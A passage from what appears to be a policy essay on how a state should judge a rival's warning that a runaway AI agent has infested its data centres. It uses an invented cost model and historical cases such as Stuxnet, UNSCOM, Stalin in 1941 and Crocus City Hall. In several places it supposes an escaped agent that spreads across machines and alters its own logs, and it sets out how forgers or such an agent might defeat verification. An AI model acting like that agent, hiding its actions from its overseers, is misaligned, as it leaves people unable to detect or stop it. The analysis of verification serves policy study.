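An invented example shows how motive, record and evidence combine. Suppose B expects that, of every 18 requests like this one, 9 are true warnings, 6 are honest mistakes and 3 are pretexts. B loses 100 points, on an arbitrary scale, if it refuses a true warning. It loses 5 points from any shutdown, and 40 more if the warning was a pretext, because A takes advantage of the shutdown.

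A request is true with probability *p* and a pretext with probability *q*. On average, B loses *p* × 100 by refusing and 5 + *q* × 40 by complying, so it should comply if refusing would lose more. Here *p* is 9 in 18 and *q* is 3 in 18, so B loses 50 by refusing and 11.7 by complying. B should turn off the machines, even though half of all such requests are wrong or dishonest.

Now suppose A's government becomes more willing to lie and issues 30 pretexts alongside the same 9 true warnings and 6 mistakes. Runaway agents are as common as before, but *p* has fallen to 0.20 and *q* has risen to 0.67. B's expected loss is now 20 if it refuses and 31.7 if it complies, so it should refuse. The extra lies have made it sensible for B to ignore the true warnings too, which harms an honest official in A as much as it harms B.

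Next, B's engineers find evidence that is eight times more likely to appear if the warning is true than if it is a mistake or a pretext. B therefore counts each true warning eight times. The 9 true warnings become 72, against 6 mistakes and 30 pretexts, and *p* rises to 0.67. The expected loss is now 66.7 from refusing and 16.1 from complying, so B should comply.

If a dishonest A can forge that evidence perfectly, B has to count the pretexts eight times too, and they swamp everything else.

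| B's situation | *p* (true) | *q* (pretext) | Cost of refusing | Cost of complying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pretexts, no evidence | 0.50 | 0.17 | 50 | 11.7 | Comply |
| 30 pretexts, no evidence | 0.20 | 0.67 | 20 | 31.7 | Refuse |
| 30 pretexts, evidence a liar can't forge | 0.67 | 0.28 | 66.7 | 16.1 | Comply |
| 30 pretexts, evidence a liar can forge perfectly | 0.23 | 0.75 | 22.6 | 35.2 | Refuse |

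B is slightly more inclined to refuse after finding forged evidence than it was with no evidence, because the forgery makes an honest mistake much less likely and most of the remaining probability goes to the pretexts.

Complying can also be the better choice for B when it thinks a request is probably false. With 9 true warnings and 6 mistakes, complying is better as long as there are no more than 18 pretexts. With 18, only 9 of the 33 requests are true.

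### Reasonable and paranoid suspicion

B's suspicion is reasonable if B bases it on A's motive, A's record and the quality of the evidence, and would become less suspicious after seeing evidence that a deceiver could not have produced. If nothing could make B less suspicious, the suspicion is paranoid.

By this test, an official who puts the chance of a pretext at two in three and refuses is reasonable if a good enough finding would change their answer. A paranoid colleague might start with the same estimate but would assume that A had forged every finding. Political psychologists call the fixed form of this belief inherent bad faith.

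A clever person can nearly always think of a way A might have faked something, and sometimes A really could have. But each such story requires A to have had particular access, skill and luck, and it should become harder to believe as the requirements pile up. It would help if B's officials wrote down, before the search began, what they would accept as proof. A paranoid sceptic could not name a standard, whereas a reasonable one could, though it might be one that nobody can meet in one night.

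B's own logs are a good place to look, because A does not keep them. But even if B's engineers find copies of the agent on machines that A never mentioned, with records of its movements going back weeks, A might still have planted the agent, and operatives with enough access could have forged the records too. B can check the logs against something that software can't easily rewrite, such as the electricity meters, which would show how hard the machines were working. However, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to tell from power use what AI chips are doing if a well-resourced state is trying to hide it. Being able to read the code would make this easier.

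A third party might be more convincing. Scher and Thiergart's methods are meant for treaties on AI development, but some would suit an emergency. Inspectors could visit a site and interview its staff, and whistleblowers could come forward. More ambitiously, inspectors could rerun part of a data centre's recorded work in a facility that both governments trust, to check whether the records are accurate. Special processors attached to AI chips could also report what the chips are doing.

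Most of these methods still need years of research, and a state's hackers might defeat them. For example, someone who extracts a chip's secret key can make the chip report a false location. Visits need no new technology, but inspectors who have to negotiate access will probably arrive too late, so B would have to admit them in advance.

The third party's own interests matter too. In the simplest two-sender case Wolitzky describes, the receiver believes the senders when they agree and does something they both dislike when they don't. B can't do quite that, but a second warning is stronger evidence if it comes from a country that competes with A than if it comes from A's ally. The second warning adds very little if both countries are relying on the same intercepted message.

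A could shut down some of its own systems, but B would need to see that A had done so, which is much the same observation problem in reverse. Because A chose when to send the request, it could have moved its important work elsewhere the day before and turned off its oldest machines. A could let B's inspectors watch, but would risk revealing secrets. In a 2023 brief on costly signals in AI, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted this tension between openness and security and warned that officials may misread a signal if they do not understand the technology behind it.

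B can combine these checks, and should prefer ones that fail for different reasons, because a forger who can write to B's logs may have no influence over a foreign inspector.

### Guesses and the clock

All the inputs in the example are guesses, and changing some of them changes the answer. If B lost an extra 400 instead of 40 by being tricked, it should refuse even when only 3 requests in 18 are pretexts, because it would lose 71.7 on average by complying and 50 by refusing. If B lost 1,000 instead of 100 by ignoring a true warning, it should comply even with 30 pretexts. Two officials who agree about A's honesty could therefore disagree about what to do, because one is more afraid of losing to A and the other is more afraid of an agent that nobody can stop.

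The three categories can also overlap. For instance, A may exploit a real emergency. In the first case, B should still comply, because even if A took full advantage of every true warning as well, B would lose 31.7 by complying and 50 by refusing. A planted agent is a bigger problem for the example, which assumes that B loses nothing by refusing a pretext. The agent may escape from the people who planted it, and B would then be refusing to stop a real danger.

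The 3 or 30 pretexts are not fixed either. If A knows that B always complies when a fingerprint matches, a dishonest A will make sure that one matches. As B's rule becomes more predictable, B has to rely more on evidence that A cannot supply.

Finally, a search takes time, and a late shutdown prevents less of the damage. Suppose the search produces the evidence that liars can't forge, but takes so long that a shutdown would prevent only a fifth of the harm. The benefit of complying then falls from 66.7 to 13.3, which is less than the loss of 16.1 from complying, so B should refuse even though it now believes the warning.

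## Case reports: sabotage and spying behind a harmless front

In the example of the 18 requests, B's best choice changed when the number of pretexts rose from 3 to 30. A real official would have to guess that number, and would probably start from history. Governments have disguised sabotage as equipment failure and have spied from inside programmes meant to protect people.

The famous cases show that these tactics exist, but B can't tell from them how common the tactics are, because undiscovered deceptions are missing from the record. So are most of the genuine inspections and vaccination campaigns, since those rarely make the news. The true share of pretexts could therefore be higher or lower than the famous cases suggest. None of the proven cases here involved a government sending a rival a false safety warning to get it to switch something off.

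### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used centrifuges, tall metal tubes that spin uranium gas very fast to separate out the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. One centrifuge separates very little, so Iran's engineers linked them in groups of 164, called cascades.

Small industrial computers called controllers ran the machinery at Natanz. According to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), an analysis from the security company Symantec, Stuxnet's creators wanted to reprogram such controllers and hide the changes from the equipment's operators. The controllers at Natanz had no internet connection, so the software probably arrived on a removable drive, which an employee may have carried in without knowing what was on it.

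Researchers have found two quite different Stuxnet attacks. Symantec's McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues described the older one in *Stuxnet 0.5*. It was in circulation by November 2007 and in development perhaps two years before that. It closed valves in the plant, and Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that this was meant to damage the centrifuges by raising the gas pressure inside them. The attack targeted a safety system that shut off faulty centrifuges while keeping the others running. The plant needed this system because Iran's centrifuges broke so often, and a single controller ran it for as many as 984 machines. Before attacking, Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then played them to the control room in a loop so that the operators saw a healthy plant.

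The later attack changed the centrifuges' speed. They were designed to turn 1,064 times a second. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, set out the sequence that Symantec had decoded:

1. For 15 minutes, Stuxnet pushed the speed up towards 1,410 turns a second, at which the aluminium tube would probably fly apart.
2. It then left the machines alone for 27 days.
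3. For 50 minutes, it slowed them towards 2 turns a second, and then brought them back to 1,064.
4. After another 27 days, it started again.

The centrifuges ran normally for all but about an hour in every eight weeks. During that hour, Stuxnet turned off the warnings that should have alerted the operators to the change of speed. The motors may not have had time to reach either extreme speed, but a centrifuge could break well before that.

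Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that studies nuclear programmes, estimated the damage from international inspectors' quarterly reports. Between November 2009 and late January 2010, Iran disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one part of the plant. In all, it replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at a plant that had 8,692 at its peak. Officials close to the inspectors said that as many as a tenth of Iran's centrifuges, or roughly 870, might fail in an ordinary year, so losing 1,000 in a few months was unusual even for such poor machines.

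VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, discovered Stuxnet in June 2010 while examining an Iranian customer's computer that kept restarting. By then, the virus had spread to computers far from Natanz. Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, recalls for months nobody wanted to believe that Iran's nuclear programme was the target. That November, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, while the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said its staff had caught the virus before it did any harm.

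David Sanger of the New York Times reported in June 2012 that the United States and Israel had developed Stuxnet together, in a programme code-named Olympic Games. His sources were unnamed officials, and neither government has formally admitted responsibility. As far as anyone has shown, Stuxnet was not a false flag (an operation built to look like someone else's work), because the attackers hid their own role without framing another country.

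### When any fault might be sabotage

Stuxnet made sabotage look like accidental failure. One of Sanger's sources said its designers expected the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. Sanger also reported that Iran's engineers eventually trusted their instruments so little that they posted people inside the plant to radio back what they saw.

The centrifuge failures had a plausible innocent explanation, which was that Iran had built one batch badly. Albright and colleagues thought this unlikely, because an earlier batch had run fairly well and faulty machines should have failed sooner, but they couldn't rule it out. Some of the evidence also did not fit an attack. They could not confirm that Natanz used the motor-control equipment that Stuxnet targeted, and the plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the months when so many centrifuges were out of use. In December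 2010, with the malicious code and years of inspection data to work from, they would only call Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, whereas B's engineers would have one evening to reach a judgment.

An official in State B who remembers Natanz has good reason to be suspicious when State A describes trouble in B's data centres as an accident. The case shows that a capable government may spend years preparing to damage a rival's most important technology while the rival's engineers blame themselves. If strange things really are happening in the data centres, a saboteur may want B to believe that an AI agent has escaped.

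But the same history should also make B less confident in dismissing the warning. Suppose B's engineers see nothing wrong on their screens and tell the minister that A is lying. The screens at Natanz also looked normal during the sabotage. An agent that can alter its own logs could make B's screens look normal too, with no saboteur involved. B would do better to copy the Iranians with the radios, and send people to look at the machines and read the electricity meters.

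Iran also briefly stopped enriching uranium at Natanz in mid-November 2010, without giving a reason. Albright and colleagues wondered whether Iran was dealing with damage from Stuxnet or trying to remove it from the plant. If Iran was trying to remove Stuxnet, it shut down its own machines to do so. B might likewise have to shut down a planted agent first and retaliate against A later.

Stuxnet is strong evidence that states will sabotage a rival's technology, but weak evidence that they would do it by requesting a shutdown. Its makers worked in secret, asked Iran for nothing, and needed it not to think about sabotage. A shutdown request would alert B to a problem and give its engineers a reason to look for the cause. A government that had spent years getting into B's data centres would lose much of that advantage by sending one.

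Flame, which researchers disclosed in May 2012, is a slightly closer parallel. This spying software turned up mostly in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East, and the Washington Post reported that the United States and Israel were behind it too. Flame's makers had forged a digital certificate so that the program appeared to come from Microsoft. An infected computer could then offer other machines on the same network a fake Windows update, which they would install.

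Security specialists tell everybody to install updates promptly, because most updates fix weaknesses that attackers could use. Flame exploited people's trust in this safety measure, as a false shutdown request would. Microsoft had no part in the attack and cancelled the certificates once it understood what had happened. Refusing all updates after Flame would have been a mistake, since ordinary criminals can easily attack unpatched computers. The sensible response was to fix how computers checked where an update came from. The equivalent for B is to improve how it checks warnings, because ignoring them all would leave it exposed to real emergencies.

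### Spies among the weapons inspectors

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations set up a commission called UNSCOM to verify that Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. This protective programme was real, but in January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies had used the inspections to spy.

*US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reported that American agents working under UN cover had listened to secret communications between the elite units that protected Saddam Hussein and had tried to track his movements. A day later, officials in Washington acknowledged receiving intelligence from the UN inspectors but called it a by-product of the search for weapons and denied that it was part of a plan to overthrow Saddam (Lippman and Goshko, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, 1999). Richard Butler, who ran the inspection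 agency, UNSCOM, insisted that his inspectors were not spies and had not helped spies (RFE/RL, *Iraq*, 1999).

A more specific account appeared in March. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises a Washington Post investigation of equipment that American technicians installed in 1996. UNSCOM needed to send pictures from its cameras in Iraqi factories to its headquarters in Baghdad. The technicians built the system and hid antennas in it that picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. FAIR, an American press-monitoring group, quotes the Post as reporting that the UN agency did not know.

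The details are uncertain because most of them came from unnamed officials. Vest and Madsen (1999) noted that press reports disagreed about which agencies were involved and how they had done it. The New York Times described a single CIA spy who had set up an automatic listening device, while Time described several military intelligence operatives planting bugs. But the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages, so the general story does not depend on anonymous sources alone.

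The danger in this case was real, and the United States also exploited it. Iraq did not intend to cooperate, according to TIME, and the inspectors turned to spying because they could not find hidden weapons by asking. Intercepted messages that revealed where Iraq was hiding something might also reveal where its president was. Vest and Madsen argue that the Americans eventually took over UNSCOM's intelligence work mainly to choose targets for bombing. If so, Iraq was right to suspect spying, even though the inspectors had good reason to look for weapons.

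The dates suggest that UNSCOM was already in deep trouble before the revelations, although Vest and Madsen also blame them for its end. The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed it, and the stories appeared in January 1999. The scandal did make it harder for the inspectors to return. Crossette (1999) reported in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* that UN officials worried it would also endanger other disarmament work. A new organisation resumed inspections in November 2002, and within weeks Saddam Hussein accused its inspectors of intelligence work too.

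He was probably wrong that time, or at least nobody has shown he was right. The new inspections did not prevent an invasion either. By March 2003, the head of the UN's nuclear agency had reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, but the United States invaded, saying it had to rid the country of weapons of mass destruction. People still disagree about how far that claim was an honest mistake and how far it was a pretext, so both those in B who distrust American warnings and those who would blame faulty intelligence can cite the case.

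UNSCOM is also a problem for the idea that a neutral third party could check A's warning. If the Post was right, most of the inspectors were honest and did not know about the antennas, so Iraq would have gained nothing by questioning them about their motives and would have had to take their equipment apart. In the running example, B could insist that inspectors use only computers that B supplies, but then the inspectors could not trust the results. Nuclear disarmament specialists have worked on a partial answer, in which inspectors bring several identical instruments and the host chooses at random which to use and which to dismantle. That could work for a device that reads power meters, but it would be much harder for software that has to search a whole data centre. It also takes preparation that nobody could do during an emergency.

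### The vaccination campaign in Abbottabad

The CIA suspected in early 2011 that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, a town in northern Pakistan. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign there, hoping his staff could get DNA from children in the compound. They apparently failed to get any, and American commandos killed bin Laden that May. In July, the Guardian revealed the scheme.

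The vaccine was genuine, but the doctor did not run the campaign as a health programme would. Patients usually need three doses. According to the Guardian, his nurses gave first doses in a poor neighbourhood in March, but in April, when the second doses were due, they moved on to the suburb where bin Laden lived. A careful local official might have suspected another purpose, though the missing doses would not have proved one, because honest campaigns also run out of money or change their plans. B could look for similar signs in a shutdown request, such as a list of data centres that does not match the places where A says the agent is.

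Unusually, two economists measured what happened after this scheme was exposed. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, studied childhood vaccination in Pakistan before and after July 2011. Many other things might have changed the national rate between the two periods, so they used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups changed over the same period.

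The Taliban had been campaigning against vaccines since the early 2000s, and the news from Abbottabad made its claims more believable. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann expected parents to take more notice of those claims in districts where Islamist parties had more support. In a brief for the Cato Institute, they explain that they used a large household survey to compare children born before and after the news, in districts with different levels of support for those parties.

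Here is an example of the method with invented numbers. Suppose that 60 of every 100 children in each of two districts were vaccinated before the news. Afterwards, the figure fell by 3, to 57, in the district with little Islamist support and by 18, to 42, in the one with a lot. If the drop of 3 reflects whatever was happening across the country, the other 15 in the second district, a quarter of the original 60, are the effect of the news and the propaganda that followed.

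Vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 per cent in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to districts at the 10th percentile. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that girls' rates fell further than boys'.

These figures describe a gap between two kinds of district, not a one-third fall in vaccination across Pakistan. If parents everywhere lost some trust in vaccines, the method would miss that damage because it would affect both groups. On the other hand, the estimate assumes that vaccination would have changed similarly in both kinds of district if the Guardian had never published its story. Fighting between militants and the army, or attacks on vaccination workers, could also have widened the gap. The study can't fully separate the effect of the CIA's actions from the effect of the Taliban's use of them, and Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann conclude that groups with an interest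 in spreading mistrust can magnify the damage.

The same kind of magnification could happen in B, although a government with its own engineers and spies is not much like parents deciding about a vaccine. Any official or company there that already opposed cooperation with A could bring up an exposed AI pretext each time a new warning arrived. In Pakistan, the people harmed by the loss of trust were mostly children who had nothing to do with the CIA or the Taliban. An exposed false shutdown request might likewise do its worst harm years later in a third country, when a true warning arrived and nobody acted on it.

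In January 2013, the deans of a dozen American schools of public health wrote to President Obama to protest the CIA's use of vaccination as a cover for spying. The White House replied in May 2014 that the CIA's director had ordered the agency in August 2013 to make no operational use of vaccination programmes or the people who work in them, and not to use genetic material obtained through such programmes.

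It is hard to know how much such a promise is worth, because outsiders can't check what the CIA does in secret and a later director could withdraw the order without telling anybody. Still, breaking a public promise would be more embarrassing than continuing a practice one had never disowned, so the letter had some value. Governments could similarly promise never to use a shutdown request in an AI emergency as cover for spying or sabotage. This would be easy to do before anyone had been caught. The White House made its promise nearly three years after the exposure, when much of the harm had already happened.

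### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

In Iraq and Pakistan, the protective programme really was cover for something else. Iran says the same of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, but has much less evidence.

The IAEA completed a report on Iran's nuclear programme on 31 May 2025. It repeated old complaints that Iran had failed to account for some nuclear material or explain past activities. On 12 June the agency's 35-country board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed nuclear sites that the IAEA had been inspecting.

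Iran accused the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of giving its enemies an excuse for war, and a foreign ministry spokesman called the allegations made there a "final pretext" (Stickings, *UN nuclear chief Grossi denies Iranian blame for war*, 2025). Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, replied that it was "absolutely absurd" to treat its report as a green light for an attack.

Iranian officials also suggested that the IAEA had given away secrets. Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog's credibility* quotes Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, as saying that the first site hit was a fuel plant whose location only the IAEA knew. Iran's Fars news agency, in a report relayed by TASS, quoted an intelligence source as saying that the IAEA had given Israel confidential letters and the names of Iranian scientists. The Jerusalem Post found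 that documents an Iranian outlet had published as proof of collusion included public records of Grossi's visits.

Neither charge is well supported. Darya Dolzikova, in RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, points out that the complaints in the report went back many years and that Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason for attacking. The report also concluded that there was no credible sign of an ongoing, undeclared and structured nuclear programme in Iran, which somebody who wanted a war would be unlikely to write. Eslami's claim would be damning if true, but he would have to rule out Israel's own spies as the source, and they stole a large part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018.

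Dolzikova concedes to Iran that, although the agency's technical staff wrote the report, the board that acted on it is a political body, and that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed the resolution. She also thinks Iran's president was reasonable to ask what guarantee Iran had against another attack if it cooperated. Other countries may conclude from the bombing that openness only helps an enemy find targets.

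Eslami said that the attackers wanted to destroy capacities that contributed to Iran's advancement and were not really targeting a bomb. A suspicious official in B would think almost exactly the same about a shutdown request. This belief is easy to hold about any technology with both civilian and military uses, because an attack on the dangerous part also damages the useful part. The damage is therefore poor evidence of the motive.

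Iran then passed a law in July 2025 suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. The IAEA (2025) said the agreement covered every site, including the bombed ones, but inspectors returned only to undamaged sites. By January 2026, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran*, they had visited all 13 undamaged sites that Iran had declared and none of the three main bombed sites.

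A new war began on 28 February, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* says that nuclear facilities were hit in this war too, while Reuters reports no major strikes on them since 2025. DW's *Iran minister says access to nuclear sites only after final deal* (2026) reports that in June an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the bombed sites except as part of a final peace deal with the United States.

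That was still roughly the position in early December. In mid-November, Iran turned down a proposal for talks on resuming inspections, telling the agency that the security situation made them impossible, according to News.at's *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Nobody outside Iran can say what has happened to its highly enriched uranium. Before the attacks in June 2025, the IAEA had verified about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

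Iran has given more than one reason for refusing inspections. In September, its ambassador to the IAEA, Najafi (2026), argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that safe access was physically impossible during a war, and noted that the IAEA had withdrawn its own people. But on 29 November, according to *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026), Eslami said that the agency could not demand inspections of the bombed sites until it was willing to condemn the attacks on them. Condemning the attacks would not make the sites any safer to visit, so at least part of the refusal looks like a protest or a bargaining position.

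Iran's best argument is fair even if every IAEA inspector is scrupulous and every report is accurate. In a statement to member countries in November, Iran said that the United States would inevitably learn what the inspectors found, because it sits on the agency's board, and that there was no solid guarantee that it would not use the information for more attacks.

The same applies to data centres. To confirm that the agent was gone, inspectors would need to know which machines it had reached, and they would probably learn how B's networks fit together, where B kept its backups and how quickly B could restart. If their report went to an organisation in which A had a seat, A would have most of what it needed to plan a real attack. B could reasonably ask the inspectors to tell outsiders only whether they had found the agent and whether it was gone, but A would then have to accept their verdict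 without seeing the evidence.

Refusing outright also causes problems, as it has for Iran. The four Western governments now describe its position as stonewalling, and they can't tell whether it is protecting its uranium from bombers or hiding it from inspectors. After nearly 18 months in which no inspector had seen the bombed sites, a government that suspected Iran of building a bomb would suspect it more and might again consider attacking. Iran's leaders would take that as proof they had been right to keep the inspectors out.

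## Case reports: true warnings from rivals that were dismissed

The United States says that, about 18 months before it bombed Iran's nuclear sites, it warned Iran that terrorists were preparing an attack in the country. The terrorists did attack, killing at least 95 people. Iran denies receiving the warning. Other governments, most famously Stalin's, certainly did receive true warnings from rivals and, at least in public, treated them as tricks.

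### Stalin in 1941

Germany and the Soviet Union had signed a non-aggression pact in 1939. By the spring of 1941, Britain badly needed allies against Germany, and Soviet entry into the war would have helped it enormously. Joseph Stalin knew this, so he had strong reason to suspect that Britain would invent a warning of a German attack.

Winston Churchill sent Stalin only one direct message before the attack, which Diamond dates to 3 April. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, quotes its opening, in which Churchill cites "sure information from a trusted agent". He then said that Germany had started moving three armoured divisions from Romania to southern Poland when it thought Yugoslavia was on its side, and had cancelled the move after a coup in Belgrade. He did not say that Germany would attack, leaving Stalin to draw the conclusion. The "trusted agent" was really a team of British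 codebreakers reading German radio messages, whom Churchill could not mention. The message took more than two weeks to reach the Soviet government, partly because the British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, didn't want to deliver it.

Many British analysts were unsure themselves. They could see German troops moving east in April and May, but War History Online's *A Terrible Mistake* explains that the troops might also have been there to pressure Stalin in secret negotiations, or because of the fighting in Yugoslavia and Greece.

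Stalin's own spies told him far more than Churchill did, but their reports were confusing too. According to Truman Anderson's (2000) review of *Grand Delusion*, by the historian Gabriel Gorodetsky, the reports often combined accurate details of German deployments with reassuring predictions about what Germany would do. On 2 June, Stalin's security chief, Lavrenty Beria, described the German forces at length, then concluded that if Germany really wanted a war, it would probably make peace with Britain first.

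British diplomats had encouraged this idea. After Hitler's deputy Rudolf Hess flew to Scotland in May hoping to arrange a peace, they played on Soviet fears that Britain might agree. This may have backfired, because anyone who expected Germany to make peace with Britain before attacking the Soviet Union could relax while Germany and Britain were still fighting.

Germany was also deceiving Stalin. Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, argued in *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973) that the Germans gave Stalin a false explanation for troops they could not hide. They led him to expect an ultimatum, which would have given him time to negotiate. In the interview *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, a Russian historian recalls that the warnings Stalin received gave different dates for the attack, and that Soviet military intelligence called some of them British provocations meant to pull the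 Soviet Union into the war.

Stalin had real grounds for doubt, but he took it too far. On 17 April, a Soviet intelligence officer in Prague correctly reported that Germany would attack in the second half of June. The source was a German officer whom Moscow already trusted. Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?* says that Stalin sent the report back with a note in red pencil: "English provocation. Sort it out!" He was blaming Britain for evidence that his own service had collected from a German. The British could in principle have fooled or recruited the German officer, but if Stalin explained away every report this way, no spy could have changed his mind.

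On 21 June 1941, according to Weapons and Warfare, Stalin ordered Moscow's anti-aircraft defences to 75 per cent readiness. But he had been stopping his generals from fully mobilising the army, and it was unprepared when Germany invaded the next day.

Gorodetsky doubts that Stalin had a better option that was safe. Anderson thinks he had more choice, partly because Stalin had worsened relations with Britain by demanding that it recognise his annexation of the Baltic states. Both historians blame him for terrifying his officials into telling him what he wanted to hear. In the running example, State B's engineers would be best placed to inspect the data centres, but their findings would be worth much less if they knew the leader had already decided State A was lying.

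### What American officials showed China

Between November 2021 and February 2022, senior American officials met senior Chinese officials about half a dozen times to warn them that Russia might invade Ukraine. The Japan Times (2022), carrying a New York Times report, says the Americans showed them intelligence on the Russian troops around Ukraine and begged them to tell Russia not to invade. Each time, the Chinese officials replied that they did not expect an invasion. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser adds that hours before the war began, the Americans were still warning China's ambassador in Washington, and Chinese officials still doubted them.

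After one meeting in December, the Americans obtained intelligence that China had passed their information to Moscow and told the Russians that the United States was trying to sow discord. Fromer's *US sought China's help to avoid Ukraine invasion* cites a source who gave the same account and said that Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Ambassador Qin Gang had discounted the idea that Russia would invade.

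All this comes from the American side, which had an interest in making China look foolish or complicit. It is also unclear how much of the intelligence the Chinese saw. The United States had given its European allies maps and details of where Russia would place its artillery and troops, and Stars and Stripes' *Intelligence community made right call on Russia invasion* (2022) reports that almost all of the American predictions came true. The published accounts of the Chinese meetings mention only the troop build-up, which China could have checked with its own satellites, though satellites could not show what Vladimir Putin meant to do with the troops.

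Chinese officials had an obvious reason to suspect a trick, since the United States, their main rival, was asking them to put pressure on Russia, their closest major partner. But rivalry can't fully explain why they dismissed the warning. French military intelligence, which had no reason to suspect a trick, also expected no invasion, because it thought Russia would lose too much by conquering Ukraine.

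China may not have been as sceptical as it seemed, either. Cyprus Mail's *China asked Russia to delay Ukraine invasion until after Olympics* (2022) describes a Western intelligence report that Chinese officials had asked Russia to wait until the Beijing Winter Olympics were over. Officials who reviewed the report found it credible, but intelligence services interpreted it differently, and the conversations may not have involved Xi Jinping. China's embassy in Washington said the claim had no basis. If the report was accurate, some Chinese officials knew roughly what Russia was planning while others were telling the Americans that no invasion was coming.

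State A would have the same trouble interpreting a refusal from State B. State B's officials might not believe the warning, or they might know about the agent and want to keep it.

The Chinese case also suggests a danger in sharing evidence. If A gives B an exact digital fingerprint of the agent's files and B passes it on to whoever built the agent, the builder can make a trivial change to the files so that the fingerprint no longer matches. B's engineers would then find nothing and conclude that A had invented the warning.

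### Crocus City Hall

On 7 March 2024, the American embassy in Moscow announced that extremists had "imminent plans" to attack large gatherings in the city, including concerts, and told Americans to avoid crowds for 48 hours. The US government had privately warned the Russian government the day before. On 22 March, gunmen attacked Crocus City Hall, a concert venue just outside Moscow, and set it on fire. They killed 150 people, according to Meduza's *U.S. sentences ISIS-K member who aided Moscow concert hall attackers* (2026).

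Three days before the attack, Putin told the leaders of the FSB, Russia's security service, that the Western warnings resembled "outright blackmail" and were meant to intimidate Russians and destabilise the country (The Kyiv Independent's *Comments show Putin dismissed Western warnings of Moscow attack as 'blackmail'* (2024) quotes the speech from Russian state media). He could plausibly have believed this. The United States was arming Ukraine against Russia, and its embassy had told people to avoid crowds a week before a presidential election. Britain, Canada, Germany and others then published similar alerts, which could have looked like a campaign.

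The two governments disagree about how specific the private warning was. American officials told the Washington Post (in a report carried by the Sun Journal) that the warning named Crocus City Hall as a potential target. The New York Times' *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack* adds that the warning had the right venue but was imprecise about timing, suggesting an attack within days. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, said the information was "too general" for Russia to fully identify the attackers (The Moscow Times, 2024).

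Both accounts may be true, since the Americans could have named the building without knowing who would attack it. Naryshkin's complaint would explain why the FSB did not arrest the gunmen beforehand, but not why they met no serious resistance at the hall or why special police units reportedly took more than an hour to arrive. Neither government has published the warning, and both had an interest in how people judged it afterwards.

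Russia did not entirely ignore the American warning, although Putin dismissed it publicly. According to one American official, the warning also covered a plot against a synagogue, and the day after receiving it the FSB said it had stopped an attack on a synagogue in Moscow. A 15-year-old who worked in the Crocus cloakroom said that managers had told staff about a possible attack and that the venue had introduced stricter checks, with dogs. Interfax's *Putin orders Russian security services step up counter-terrorism operations* reported that even the "blackmail" speech included an order to strengthen counter-terrorism work. A leader's public scorn is therefore a poor guide to what the security services are doing, and State B might denounce a shutdown request on television while its engineers quietly searched for the agent.

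Some American officials suspected that the Russians lowered their guard when nothing happened in the days after 7 March. If so, the 48-hour deadline did harm, because the warning seemed wrong once the deadline had passed.

The United States earned little trust after its warning proved correct. ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, claimed responsibility for the attack, but Russian authorities said the attackers had acted in Ukraine's interest. In September 2026, an American court sentenced an ISIS-K member, Mohammad Sharifullah, to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors said he had told the gunmen how to use their weapons and had stayed in touch with them during the attack. Some people even took the warning as proof that the United States had ordered the massacre, a claim that *US warning Russia about a terror attack doesn't mean the US ordered it* (Asiedu and Jacobson, 2024) rebuts. State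 A could expect the same reaction if State B found the agent exactly where A had said it would be.

### Kerman

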